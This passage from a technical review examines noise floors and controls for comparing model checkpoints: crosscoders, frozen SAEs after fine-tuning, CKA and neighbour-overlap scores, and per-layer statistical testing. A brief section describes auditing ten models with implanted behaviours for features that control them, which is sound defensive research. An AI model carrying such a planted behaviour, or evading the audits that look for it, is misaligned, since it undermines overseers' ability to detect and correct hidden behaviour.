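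$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\| (h^B - h^A) - \sum_{j \in \text{non-shared}} f_j\,(d_j^B - d_j^A) \right\|^2.$$

Kassem and colleagues checked whether their method for finding small differences could also report differences that don't exist by applying it to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative decoder norms of the non-shared features ranged from 0.492 to 0.506, so a feature's two decoders differed in length by at most about 3%. No features stood out the way they did after real fine-tuning.

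This is good evidence that reserving so many non-shared features does not by itself produce extreme norms. But the test is easier to pass than it looks, because $h^B - h^A$ is zero on matched inputs when the models are identical, and the added loss therefore directly penalises any difference between the decoders.

Even an L1 crosscoder could pass a test on two identical copies of a model. Minder and colleagues start both models' encoders and decoders from the same weights. If the activations were also identical, both sides would receive the same updates throughout training, and every relative norm would stay at 0.5. Complete shrinkage occurs only when a concept is stronger in one model than in the other, which cannot happen with identical copies.

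A harder test would introduce a known difference. The researcher could copy one model's activations, weaken a few known directions to 30% of their strength, and train a crosscoder on the original and the altered copy. The correct relative norm for those directions is 0.23, so a value of 0 would reveal shrinkage.

Comparing identical copies also doesn't measure the side effects of fine-tuning. To rule those out, a researcher needs control models fine-tuned on similar but harmless data, like those of Petrowitsch and colleagues.

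Kassem and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0% across ten models with implanted behaviours, but they count a false positive when a method finds no feature that controls the behaviour, which most researchers would call a miss. They examined the three features with the most extreme norms in each model, and in most cases only the top one had a systematic effect.

### Reserving features for each model

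Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, set in advance which features are exclusive to one model. Their dedicated feature crosscoder has one group of features for model A, one for model B and one for both. A feature in A's group has no decoder for B, so training does not reward it for becoming shared.

The case for this design is that ordinary crosscoders learn exclusive features late or not at all. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model. Averaged over five seeds, the dedicated version recovered more of those 102 than an ordinary crosscoder, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts. It usually also had more false positives, some of which were shared concepts assigned to an exclusive group. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept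 this for safety audits because missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

They also retrained a crosscoder for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, for a total of three runs with different seeds. A Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in all three runs. A Llama feature for American exceptionalism appeared in two, as did more specific features for pro-China narratives. A feature's absence from a single run is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

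Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) object in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* that many features in the reserved groups still correspond to shared concepts. They offer no new experiment, but the objection fits the artificial-data results and follows from the design. Reserving 5% of a 131,072-feature dictionary creates about 6,550 exclusive slots, and training can fill them with useful features even if the two models are identical. All of those features would have relative norms of exactly 0 or 1.

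Evidence of change therefore has to come from a separate test, such as latent scaling, rather than from the number of reserved features or their norms. The noise floor is how the reserved features score on that test when both models are the same. Comparing checkpoints may be particularly hard. In preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", in which each model's group of reserved features learns its own version of the same concept.

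Hu and colleagues propose modelling the change directly with an adapter that runs beside the base model's feedforward layers and learns only what must be added to reproduce the fine-tuned model. If the two models were identical, nothing would need to be added, and the sparsity penalty should push every feature to zero. When the models differ, a feature can reflect either a new computation or a slight rotation or rescaling of an old one. About 48% of the features in their main adapter looked like ordinary language features, and only about 9% were directly related to reasoning behaviour.

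### Crosscoders across pretraining

A crosscoder can include more than two checkpoints. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion parameters, to follow how the models learned subject–verb agreement. For each feature, they estimated how much removing it would weaken the model's preference for the correct word at each checkpoint, then divided the absolute effect at each checkpoint by the total across checkpoints.

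Their loss sums the decoder norms as the L1 crosscoder above does, so it can also cause complete shrinkage. If a concept grows gradually during pretraining, the penalty can hold its decoder at zero until the concept is strong enough, making it seem to emerge later and more suddenly than it did. Measuring effects instead of norms does not avoid this, because removing a feature has no effect at a checkpoint where its decoder is zero.

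Decoupling could also explain why some features seem to disappear and return. One Pythia feature, for the word piece "man", had 52% of its effect at 1 billion tokens, 1% at 4 billion and 46% at 286 billion. The model may have stopped using the feature and then started again, or it may have kept the concept throughout and represented it with a different feature at 4 billion tokens. Fitting the feature's direction to the middle checkpoint's activations, as in latent scaling, would help distinguish these explanations.

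Bayazit and colleagues checked reconstruction with three seeds. Replacing the model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions mostly raised the prediction loss by less than 0.2, even at early checkpoints. This shows that fit quality is repeatable, but not that the same features emerge at the same time in each run. Crosscoders trained on pairs of checkpoints led to similar conclusions to those trained on triplets, which is a partial test of whether the features and their timing are repeatable. Comparing the emergence times of matched features across seeds would give a direct noise floor.

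*Learning to Read Out* (2026) applies the idea to weights instead of activations. It fits one dictionary across many pretraining checkpoints to the matrix that turns final activations into token scores. Across checkpoints, each feature keeps its index and its activation for each token, but its direction and length can change. The fit uses no text sample, so text sampling adds no refit noise, but different seeds could still give different features.

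### Applying a base model's dictionary after fine-tuning

Carrying one SAE over unchanged also keeps the features the same across checkpoints. Chopra (2026) used this design on the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*. Chopra fine-tuned separate copies on logical inference, mathematics, refusing harmful requests and tool use, then encoded the activations from before and after fine-tuning with the same published SAEs.

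The raw activations remained similar, with cosines of at least 0.960, but the SAE's feature activations diverged much more. On the logical inference task (MultiNLI), the cosines after training on 2,000 examples were:

| Layer | Raw activations | SAE feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.996 | 0.874 |
| 13 | 0.992 | 0.830 |
| 22 | 0.960 | 0.557 |

Chopra concludes that meaning changed substantially even though the raw activations stayed stable. The SAE was frozen, so the difference must come from a change in the model, but it is unclear how much the SAE magnifies an ordinary change.

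A raw cosine of 0.960 is not especially high, because for vectors of equal length it corresponds to a shift 28% as long as the activation vector. A component that is the same for every token can also inflate raw cosines. If that component made up 90% of the squared length, a total cosine of 0.96 would mean that the rest of the vector had a cosine of only 0.60. These SAEs subtract a learned offset before encoding, which could remove much of that component, so this inflation may explain some of the gap between 0.960 and 0.557.

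Thresholding can widen the gap further. These JumpReLU SAEs have a threshold of 1, so when a feature's pre-activation falls from 1.05 to 0.95, its activation falls from 1.05 to 0. If all active features were equally strong, replacing 44% of them would be enough to lower the cosine between the feature activations to about 0.56. Some replacements may matter little, because a large dictionary can contain near-duplicates. If two features have decoder directions with a cosine of 0.9, swapping one for the other changes the reconstruction only slightly but counts as a complete change in the feature activations.

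Thresholding is probably not the whole explanation. At layer 22, the raw cosine was 0.976 for tool use and 0.980 for refusal, while the cosines of the feature activations were 0.873 and 0.707. Refusal had the smaller raw shift but the larger change in features, which suggests that the direction of the shift matters as well as its size. However, the two tasks used different test texts, and the tool-use test had only 13 examples.

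The most useful control would be to add the shift that fine-tuning caused on one token to the base activation of another, randomly chosen token, and encode the result. If the cosine again falls to about 0.56, the SAE has only magnified a shift of that size and general direction. If it stays near 0.80, fine-tuning changed the features in a way that depends on what each token means. Shifts of the same length in random directions would test the effect of size alone. Chopra perturbs the base activations only along directions in which fine-tuning moved them, and so has no such baseline.

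The old SAE may also fit the fine-tuned model poorly, which needs a different check. A rise in reconstruction error after fine-tuning would show this, but Chopra does not report that error. A poor fit can also hide changes, since the old dictionary has no feature for a concept that fine-tuning created. Briefly training the SAE further on the new model, with the null-step control as the floor, would help reveal both problems.

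Chopra also reports that refusal training has an unusually strong effect on early layers, based on 30 "flipped" features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But the analysis keeps the ten most frequently flipped features for each direction of change it classes as an outlier, so the counts mean only that there were three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

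## Similarity scores between representations

A frozen dictionary can magnify a small shift in the activations, and a newly trained one adds its own noise. Similarity scores avoid both problems because they work on the activations directly. But they reduce a whole layer to one number, and a few unusual directions or inputs can largely determine that number.

### Two ways to compare arrangements

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts with two tables of activations, $X$ and $Y$, one from each checkpoint. Row $i$ of both tables holds the activations for the same input, which can be a token or a whole text. After subtracting each column's mean, linear CKA is

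$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries.

CKA is also a cosine, taken between the two checkpoints' Gram matrices treated as long lists of numbers. The Gram matrix $K = XX^\top$ contains the dot product of the activations for every pair of inputs, so it shows which inputs the checkpoint represents alike. Rotating all the activations leaves these dot products the same, so CKA doesn't change even if the rotation moves every probe direction.

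*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) brought CKA to neural networks. Many earlier scores ignored every invertible linear transformation, not only rotations. The paper showed that such scores can't measure similarity meaningfully when there are more dimensions than inputs, because a linear transformation can then turn almost any arrangement of the inputs into any other.

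Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap uses only the inputs closest to each other. For each input, the researcher lists the $k$ most similar inputs at each checkpoint and calculates the share that appear in both lists. The score is the average share over all inputs.

Neither score involves any fitting, so an unchanged checkpoint always scores exactly 1 against itself on the same inputs. The split-half comparison used for probes doesn't work here, because each row must be the same input in both tables, and comparing one half of the inputs with the other would pair unrelated texts. The noise floor depends instead on the choice of inputs, a bias that varies with the number of inputs, and the variation between training runs.

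### Why unrelated representations score above zero

Two networks with nothing in common can still have Gram matrices whose cosine is far above zero. Every input has a large dot product with itself in both networks, so both matrices have large positive diagonals. In a space of many dimensions, the dot products between different inputs are small by comparison, so both matrices are roughly multiples of the identity.

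Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, approximate the biased centered kernel alignment score for random data. If both networks have $d$ dimensions and there are $m$ inputs, the approximation simplifies to $d/(d+m+1)$. With 4,096 dimensions, this chance level is 0.80 for 1,000 inputs, 0.29 for 10,000 and 0.04 for 100,000.

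Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, which lowers the chance level. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, derive the exact average over all ways of shuffling one model's inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{CKA}] = \frac{\sqrt{\text{PR}_X\,\text{PR}_Y}}{m-1}, \qquad \text{PR} = \frac{(\operatorname{tr} K)^2}{\|K\|_F^2}.$$

Here $K$ is the centred Gram matrix, and PR is its participation ratio, a measure of effective dimension. PR is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction, and 50 if it is spread equally over 50 directions. With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated models have an average CKA of 0.05 if each has an effective dimension of 50, and 0.20 if each has one of 200. Training can therefore raise CKA between two models just by spreading their activations over more directions.

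The chance level for neighbour overlap is $k/(m-1)$ in any dimension, because a random list of $k$ neighbours comes from the $m-1$ other inputs. With $k = 10$ and $m = 1{,}024$, this is about 0.01.

Debiased CKA removes the effect of the diagonals. It replaces the products in the formula with

$$H(K, L) = \frac{1}{m(m-3)}\left[\operatorname{tr}(\tilde K \tilde L) + \frac{(\mathbf 1^\top \tilde K \mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top \tilde L \mathbf 1)}{(m-1)(m-2)} - \frac{2\,\mathbf 1^\top \tilde K \tilde L \mathbf 1}{m-2}\right],$$

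where $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ are the two Gram matrices with zeros on their diagonals and $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. The score is $H(K,L)/\sqrt{H(K,K)\,H(L,L)}$. Shi and colleagues show that its average over shuffles is exactly zero, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/(m(m-3))}$, or 0.0014 for 1,024 inputs. An unchanged checkpoint still scores 1.

Murphy and colleagues wrote their paper because researchers kept using biased CKA even though the correction was available. They compared layers of image classifiers with fMRI and MEG recordings of people's brains. When they shuffled the images so that the recordings no longer matched, biased CKA fell only slightly for fMRI and not at all for MEG. Debiased CKA was zero for all the shuffled data and slightly positive for the correctly matched fMRI recordings.

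### Null calibration and the convergence debate

Debiasing is specific to CKA. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose a calibration that works for any similarity score:

1. Calculate the score $s$ with the inputs correctly matched.
2. Shuffle the rows of one table and calculate the score again. Repeat this, say, 200 times.
3. Sort all 201 scores, including the real one, and take the 191st smallest as the threshold $\tau$. This is the 95% quantile.
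4. Rescale the real score so that the threshold becomes 0 and perfect similarity stays at 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.84 becomes 0.20 if the threshold is 0.80, but 0.83 if the threshold is 0.05. The method assumes that unrelated inputs are interchangeable. Tokens from the same document are not, so a researcher who compares tokens should keep each document's tokens together when shuffling.

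Gröger and colleagues used the method to test the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that the representations of different models, even vision and language models, converge as the models become more capable. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model on 1,024 captioned images. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that the representations converge in which inputs are close together, but found little evidence that the overall arrangement of inputs converges.

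Shi and colleagues reply that the CKA trend may be weaker because the calibration was applied to a maximum over layer pairs. At fixed layers, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its direction in all four language model families they tested, so they consider it an open question whether the overall arrangement of representations converges.

They also found that preprocessing can reverse the result. For the BLOOMZ models, CKA at the middle layer increased with model size (rank correlation 0.70) when they clipped extreme activations and then scaled each vector to length 1. Without the clipping, it decreased with size at every step (−1.00). The correlation between neighbour overlap and size also reversed, from 0.84 to −0.92. Two checkpoints therefore need identical preprocessing, and a trend that depends on the clipping is weak evidence about the models.

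### Why chance is the wrong reference for change

Shuffling suits the convergence debate but, like the other chance-level nulls, it can't show whether two checkpoints differ. In *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts*, Samiei, Jamalkhah and Soleymani Baghshah (2026) trained pairs of agents to describe images to each other, then compared how the sender and the receiver represented the messages. CKA was 0.92 to 0.97 on four datasets, and 0.003 to 0.006 with shuffled inputs. They describe this as evidence of similar representations, but caution that it doesn't show the two agents would behave alike.

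A similarity score of 0.92 between two checkpoints would indicate a large change if neighbouring checkpoints normally scored 0.999. Null calibration doesn't help identify such a change, because with a threshold near 0.005 it barely lowers the score.

A low score is also easy to over-interpret. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on clean and noisy data and calls a low CKA "definitive evidence" of a fundamental change in how the inputs relate to one another. A low CKA does rule out a pure rotation, but to attribute the change to the noisy data, we also need the CKA between two models fine-tuned on clean data with different seeds.

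Shuffling can set the reference too low even for questions about chance, because it destroys similarity that comes from the inputs. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) compared an image classifier with an untrained network and with one trained on random labels. CKA was high in the early layers in both comparisons, although the networks had very different filters. Showing that training made two models alike therefore requires a comparison with untrained models.

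### Finding the score expected under no change

On fixed inputs, any score below 1 that isn't due to rounding error means the representations changed. But every training step changes the activations a little, so a useful reference has to measure how much change is ordinary, or how much the score depends on the chosen inputs. The table gives made-up reference scores for comparing a base model with a fine-tuned one, where the debiased CKA between the two is 0.90.

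| Reference | Example | What it says about the 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled inputs | 0.00 | The two models still have much in common |
| 95% interval over samples of inputs | 0.88 to 0.92 | Other text of the same kind would give a similar score |
| Two late pretraining checkpoints | 0.99 | Fine-tuning changed the layer more than that stretch of pretraining did |
| Two fine-tuning runs with different seeds | 0.89 | Slightly more than half of the change varies between runs |

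The last row needs some arithmetic. Because CKA is a cosine, $1 - \text{CKA}$ is half the squared distance between the two Gram matrices after scaling each to length 1. The distance from the base model contains the luck of one fine-tuning run, while the distance between two runs contains the luck of both. The part of the change that the runs share is therefore, on average,

$$(1 - \text{CKA}_{\text{base, tuned}}) - \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{CKA}_{\text{run 1, run 2}}) = 0.10 - 0.055 = 0.045.$$

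Without the factor of one half, the result would be −0.01, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the fine-tuning recipe had no consistent effect.

**Resampled inputs.** To see how much the score depends on the inputs, the researcher recalculates it on many subsets of them. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) did this 500 times for pairs of vision models and found that linear CKA was stable with 10,000 images per subset. A version of CKA that gives most weight to nearby inputs varied slightly more, even with 30,000.

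It's better to draw these subsets without replacement. An ordinary bootstrap draws some inputs more than once, and each copy's nearest neighbour is another copy at both checkpoints, which inflates neighbour overlap. Copies also inflate debiased CKA, because an input's dot product with itself then appears off the diagonal, where the correction doesn't remove it. If the inputs are tokens, it's better to draw whole documents.

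Testing on a new sample of the same kind of text doesn't show how scores would change on different text. Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, measured CKA between neighbouring layers of a Llama 2 chat model on five test sets, from arithmetic problems to general instructions. The layers ranked similarly on all five, with rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.95. This agreement supports claims about which layers differ most, but not about exact scores.

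Neighbour overlap also depends on the number of inputs. With more inputs and the same $k$, the nearest neighbours are closer together, so the score measures finer distinctions. Shi and colleagues increased the number of images from 256 to 16,384 with $k = 10$, and the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The overlap between Pythia-410M models trained with different seeds hardly changed. The effect may therefore be small for two checkpoints of one model, but using the same $k$ and number of inputs for the floor and the comparison avoids having to assume this.

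**Neighbouring checkpoints** show how much the score ordinarily falls over a given number of steps. The checkpoints have to be compared directly with each other. Many papers plot a map of CKA between all pairs of layers in one model, but that map can stay the same while the representations change. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, followed an image classifier through 300 passes over its training data. The classifier's map changed little after the twentieth pass, but direct comparisons with the final model showed that the representations settled much later.

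The same problem affects maps from different seeds. *Logic Before Language* (2026) trained language models with three seeds and reports correlations above 0.99 between their maps. The layers therefore relate to one another in nearly the same way in each run, but CKA between the runs could be much lower, so these correlations don't provide a noise floor for it.

**Retrained runs.** Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, counted a difference as detectable only if it exceeded the typical distance between networks trained with different seeds. That distance can be large compared with the effect being studied. *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (2026) varied the strength of a training penalty meant to make representations of different people's brain activity more alike. Across several measures of similarity, the seed explained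 57% to 69% of the variance and the penalty only 13% to 29%. One measure fell from 0.153 without the penalty to 0.135 at full strength, but its standard deviation across the three unpenalised runs was 0.085. With only one run at each setting, the study could easily have found a large effect in either direction.

### How CKA can hide change

Nguyen and colleagues write CKA in terms of principal components, the perpendicular directions that account for the most variance:

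$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i^X \lambda_j^Y \,(u_i^X \cdot u_j^Y)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda_i^X)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda_j^Y)^2}}.$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance along component $i$, and $u_i$ lists the inputs' positions along it, scaled to length 1. Each match's weight is proportional to the product of the two components' variances, so a component with a tenth of the variance has about a hundredth of the weight.

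Suppose one direction accounts for 90% of the variance and 100 others share the remaining 10% equally. If training keeps the first direction and completely replaces the other 100, CKA is still 0.9999, so the score can be nearly perfect even when almost everything the layer represents has changed.

Some language models are close to this example. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that one or two components account for 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers of models such as Qwen2.5-1.5B and GPT-2, where a few activations are extremely large. It also found that Llama 3 8B and an OLMo 7B model need hundreds of components to reach that share. A CKA of 0.99 is therefore much stronger evidence of stability in the Llama and OLMo models than in Qwen2.5-1.5B and GPT-2.

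Ding and colleagues tested how much of a representation can be deleted before CKA detects the change. They deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, starting with the smallest, and compared the result with the original. CKA did not detect a difference until 97% of the components had been deleted, by which point the accuracy of a sentiment probe had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). Orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap, detected the change after 85% had been deleted, when the probe's accuracy was 70%.

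CKA also falls slowly at first even when the change affects all directions. Shi and colleagues show that if random changes to the squared distances between inputs have standard deviation $\sigma$, and the original squared distances have overall spread $\varsigma$, then CKA is about $1/\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2/\varsigma^2}$. CKA is therefore still about 0.98 when $\sigma$ is a fifth of $\varsigma$, and about 0.89 when $\sigma$ is half of $\varsigma$.

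One remedy is to remove the dominant directions before calculating the score. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) identifies the five highest-variance coordinates in one set of activations and drops them from both sets, which also makes sense for checkpoints. Even a single direction can strongly affect the score. When Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, removed only the first principal component from a set of activations, the CKA with the original fell to 0.27. Reporting the score with and without the dominant directions, each with its own floor, shows whether those directions account for the result.

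### How a few inputs can exaggerate it

CKA can also fall sharply when almost all the representations are unchanged. Davari and colleagues prove that if the representations of some inputs move far enough in one direction while the rest stay fixed, CKA drops to a low limit. If only one input's representation moves, the limit is roughly $\sqrt{\text{PR}}/m$. With $m = 10{,}000$ inputs and an effective dimension of $\text{PR} = 100$, that is 0.001.

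In this example, the input has to move roughly 40 times the length of a typical centred activation vector to halve the CKA. But if 1% of the inputs move together, about 4 times that length is enough. This could happen in fine-tuning if, for instance, the model starts to treat chat-template markers very differently from other tokens.

Such a shift doesn't have to affect what the model can do with the layer. Davari and colleagues took a classifier's activations for 10,000 images and moved one class away from the others without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA fell almost to zero, but the same linear classifier was over 90% accurate on both versions. They also trained a network to have very different CKA values between its layers, which lowered its accuracy only from 85.9% to 85.4%.

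*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found a similar result in language models. It trained models to have low CKA with one another to try to make them process text differently, but their predictions stayed much the same. Ordinary training doesn't aim at a particular CKA, so these experiments show that such results are possible but not how common they are.

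Extra noise can have the same effect as moving a few inputs. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives that if one of two identical representations gains strong random variation in directions the task doesn't use, CKA falls to at most about $\sqrt{k/m}$, where $k$ is the number of dimensions in the original representation and $m$ is the number of inputs. With 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, the bound is about 0.1.

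Nguyen and colleagues found that dominant inputs occur naturally in large image classifiers. A small group of images with similar backgrounds produced much larger activations than the rest and largely determined the CKA between layers. Removing the most dominant 10% of images eliminated the large blocks of similar layers in all three networks they examined, and in one network removing 1% was enough. The dominant images had blue backgrounds with one seed and white backgrounds with another, and they changed during training. CKA between two checkpoints can therefore be low mainly because different inputs dominate each one.

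A simple check is to find the 1% of inputs with the largest centred activations at either checkpoint, remove them from both, and recalculate the score and its floor. Neighbour overlap is another check, because one input can affect only its own neighbour list and the lists it appears in, however far it moves. But slight changes can swap an input's tenth- and eleventh-nearest neighbours, because the eleventh is typically only a few percent further away, as Shi and colleagues note.

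Using both scores helps locate a change. If CKA falls below its floor and neighbour overlap doesn't, a few inputs or one dominant direction probably moved. If neighbour overlap falls below its floor while CKA stays near 1, the change is probably in low-variance directions that barely affect CKA, and probes for specific properties are a better way to identify it.

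## One floor per layer or one for the whole model

Researchers repeat the comparison at every layer to find where in a model a change happened. They can estimate a separate noise floor for each layer (a per-layer floor) or a single one from all the layers together (a pooled floor). Pooling bases the estimate on more data, but it assumes the layers are about equally noisy, and often they aren't.

### Why some layers are noisier than others

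A Jacobian lens is noisier at early layers because it summarises the effect of all the later layers, and an early layer has more of them ahead of it. In *Anthropic's J-Lens*, the error at layer 4 is four times the error at layer 20, so a lens at layer 4 needs 16 times as many prompts to be equally precise. *olmo-3-7b-jlens*, a page for a planned set of lenses, warns that early layers can still be unreliable after 1,000 prompts, even though late layers converge tightly. The noise is zero at the layer where the lens measures its effects, because the Jacobian there is the identity for any prompts.

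The per-checkpoint lenses in *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* are all for layer 20, so their refit similarity of 0.9870 is a poor guide to other layers. That similarity corresponds to a $v$ of 0.013. At a layer with four times the error, $v$ would be 16 times as large, and refits would have a cosine of only 0.83.

Activation scale affects any score measured in the activations' units. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so the vectors tend to get longer with depth. If their length doubles, the distance between two difference-in-means directions also doubles, even though the cosine stays the same.

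Noise in these directions also depends on how well a layer separates the two classes. By Varshney's formula, the noisiest of the six layers described earlier had 3.4 times the $v$ of the quietest.

Effective dimension determines how much the refit similarity varies from one pair of refits to the next. The cosine between two independent noise vectors averages zero and has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{\text{PR}}$, where PR is the participation ratio of the noise. In the simple noise model, this adds a random term to the refit cosine with a standard deviation of

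$$\frac{v}{(1+v)\sqrt{\text{PR}}}.$$

With $v = 0.1$, that is 0.0045 at a layer with an effective dimension of 400 and 0.045 at a layer with an effective dimension of 4. The average refit similarity is 0.91 at both layers, but it varies ten times as much at the second. A few outlier coordinates with very large values can make the effective dimension this low, as in the middle layers of GPT-2.

It is hard to predict which layers have a high effective dimension. Shi and colleagues found the highest values in the first two layers of most BLOOMZ models, but in the late layers of the LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA models.

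### What a pooled floor gets wrong

Suppose that the difference between two refits has a standard deviation of 0.002 at layer A and 0.020 at layer B. Pooling averages the variances:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.002^2 + 0.020^2}{2}} \approx 0.014.$$

The researcher then measures a change of 0.015 at A and 0.030 at B.

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Measured change | 0.015 | 0.030 |
| In the layer's own standard deviations | 7.5 | 1.5 |
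| In pooled standard deviations | 1.1 | 2.1 |

With the pooled floor and the usual cut-off of about two standard deviations, a change at A would have to reach 14 of that layer's own standard deviations to count, so the researcher would miss clear changes smaller than that. At B, ordinary noise would lead the researcher to report a change in an unchanged model 16% of the time instead of 5%.

Pooling the floor's average level across layers is just as risky. If refits have a similarity of 0.99 at one layer and 0.80 at another, the pooled value is about 0.90. A drop from 0.99 to 0.93 at the stable layer then looks like no change, because 0.93 is still above the pooled value. The noisy layer appears to have lost similarity even when it stays at its usual 0.80.

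*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) measured the errors caused by assuming one baseline for all layers. Braun used probes at each layer to detect whether a model had seen a benchmark during training. The probes separate benchmark items from similar unseen items, but they can succeed without any memorisation if the two sets differ in topic or style. In simulations, a test that assumed the same baseline at every layer gave false positives up to 72% of the time when these surface differences became easier to read with depth, and had no power when they became harder to read. Using a separate baseline for each layer reduced the 72% false positive rate to 5%. On real Pythia models, the baseline varied by up to 29.1 accuracy points between layers.

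### How a few refits mislead

A per-layer floor avoids these errors, but it usually rests on only three to five refits. With five, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, and among 32 layers some estimates will be far off by chance. If all the layers were equally noisy and their estimates independent, the smallest of the 32 estimates would typically be a third of the true value. Dividing by that estimate would make an ordinary fluctuation look three times as large as it should, so that layer could easily rank first for change relative to noise.

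Pooling solves this problem if the layers are alike. Five refits at one layer give 4 degrees of freedom and a $t$ cut-off of 2.78, while pooling 32 layers gives 128 degrees of freedom and a cut-off of 1.98. The real gain is smaller because each refit normally uses the same prompts at every layer, so one odd sample distorts all of them.

Braun's per-layer baseline had a similar weakness. It came from a random split of the unseen items, and the test treated it as exact. When Braun repeated the split with other seeds in four audits of deliberately contaminated models, the standard deviation of the correction was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the null distribution. Including this variation widens the null by a factor of 1.6 to 1.9 and raises the p-value of the only significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745. Braun now requires at least eight split seeds to measure how uncertain the baseline is.

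The baseline also needs as much data as the comparison. In one of Braun's two simulators, using half as many items for the baseline raised the false positive rate from 6.7% to 21.7%. Sample size affects probe accuracy by a different amount at each layer, so a constant correction wouldn't have fixed this.

### Shrinking each layer towards a common value

A compromise is to move each layer's variance part of the way towards a common one. Let $s_\ell^2$ be the variance at layer $\ell$ from $K$ refits, with $d = K - 1$ degrees of freedom, and let $s_0^2$ be the common variance. The shrunken variance is

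$$\tilde{s}_\ell^2 = \frac{d_0 s_0^2 + d\, s_\ell^2}{d_0 + d},$$

where $d_0$ sets the weight of the common value. The statistician Gordon Smyth developed this version in 2004 for gene-expression experiments, which measure thousands of genes in a few samples.

Smyth's method estimates both $s_0$ and $d_0$ from the data. With five refits per layer, sampling error alone would make the natural log of the variance differ across equally noisy layers with a standard deviation of 0.80. If the observed standard deviation is no larger than that, the method sets $d_0$ to infinity and gives every layer the common floor. The more it exceeds 0.80, the smaller $d_0$ becomes and the more weight each layer's own estimate gets.

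Suppose 16 of a model's 32 layers are as noisy as layer A above and the other 16 are as noisy as layer B. The method then gives a $d_0$ of about 1 and an $s_0$ of about 0.003. It raises the standard deviation at A from 0.002 to 0.0023 and lowers the one at B from 0.020 to 0.018. The measured changes are now 6.5 standard deviations at A and 1.7 at B, so only the change at A exceeds the $t$ cut-off of 2.6. Simply averaging each layer's variance with the pooled variance would have missed the change at A, because it would have been only 1.5 standard deviations.

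Researchers can also pool the shape of the noise across layers without pooling its size. They standardise the refits at each layer by subtracting the layer's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, then combine them across layers. The combined distribution can show, for example, that extreme refits are more common than a normal distribution predicts. Five refits at a single layer are too few to show this. The mean and standard deviation used to standardise each refit should come from the other refits at that layer. Otherwise, with five refits, none can be more than 1.8 standard deviations from the mean, and the tails look too short.

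### Testing every layer at once

Even with an accurate floor at every layer, testing many layers produces false alarms. With 32 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{32}$, or about 81%. Dividing the 5% among the layers keeps that chance to at most 5%, but it requires at least seven fits per checkpoint, as calculated earlier. It is also stricter than necessary when layers are correlated, as they usually are, because each layer builds on the residual stream from the one before.

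The maximum-statistic procedure, which Peter Westfall and Stanley Young published in 1993, takes the correlation into account. With five fits at each checkpoint, it works as follows:

1. At each layer, calculate how much more the fits differ between checkpoints than within them.
2. Shuffle the checkpoint labels among the ten fits, with the same shuffle at every layer, and recalculate. Go through all 126 distinct labellings, including the real one.
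3. Standardise each layer's values by their mean and standard deviation over the 126 labellings.
4. For each labelling, record only the largest standardised value at any layer.
5. Report a change at a layer if no more than six of the 126 maxima are as large as its real value.

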